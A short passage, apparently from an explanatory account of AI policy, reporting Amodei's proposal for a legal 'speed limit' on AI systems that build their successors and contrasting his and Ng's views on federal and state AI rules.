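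Amodei made a more specific proposal in a second essay around the beginning of December, after elections in which the Democrats won both houses of Congress. He wanted a legal "speed limit" on AI systems that build their successors. *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic already applies a 14-day version to itself. The limit would apply first to companies whose AI already does much of their research, including Anthropic, and not to small companies that build products on somebody else's model. Amodei also wanted federal rules to set a minimum that states could exceed, whereas Ng wanted federal rules to override state limits on AI development.
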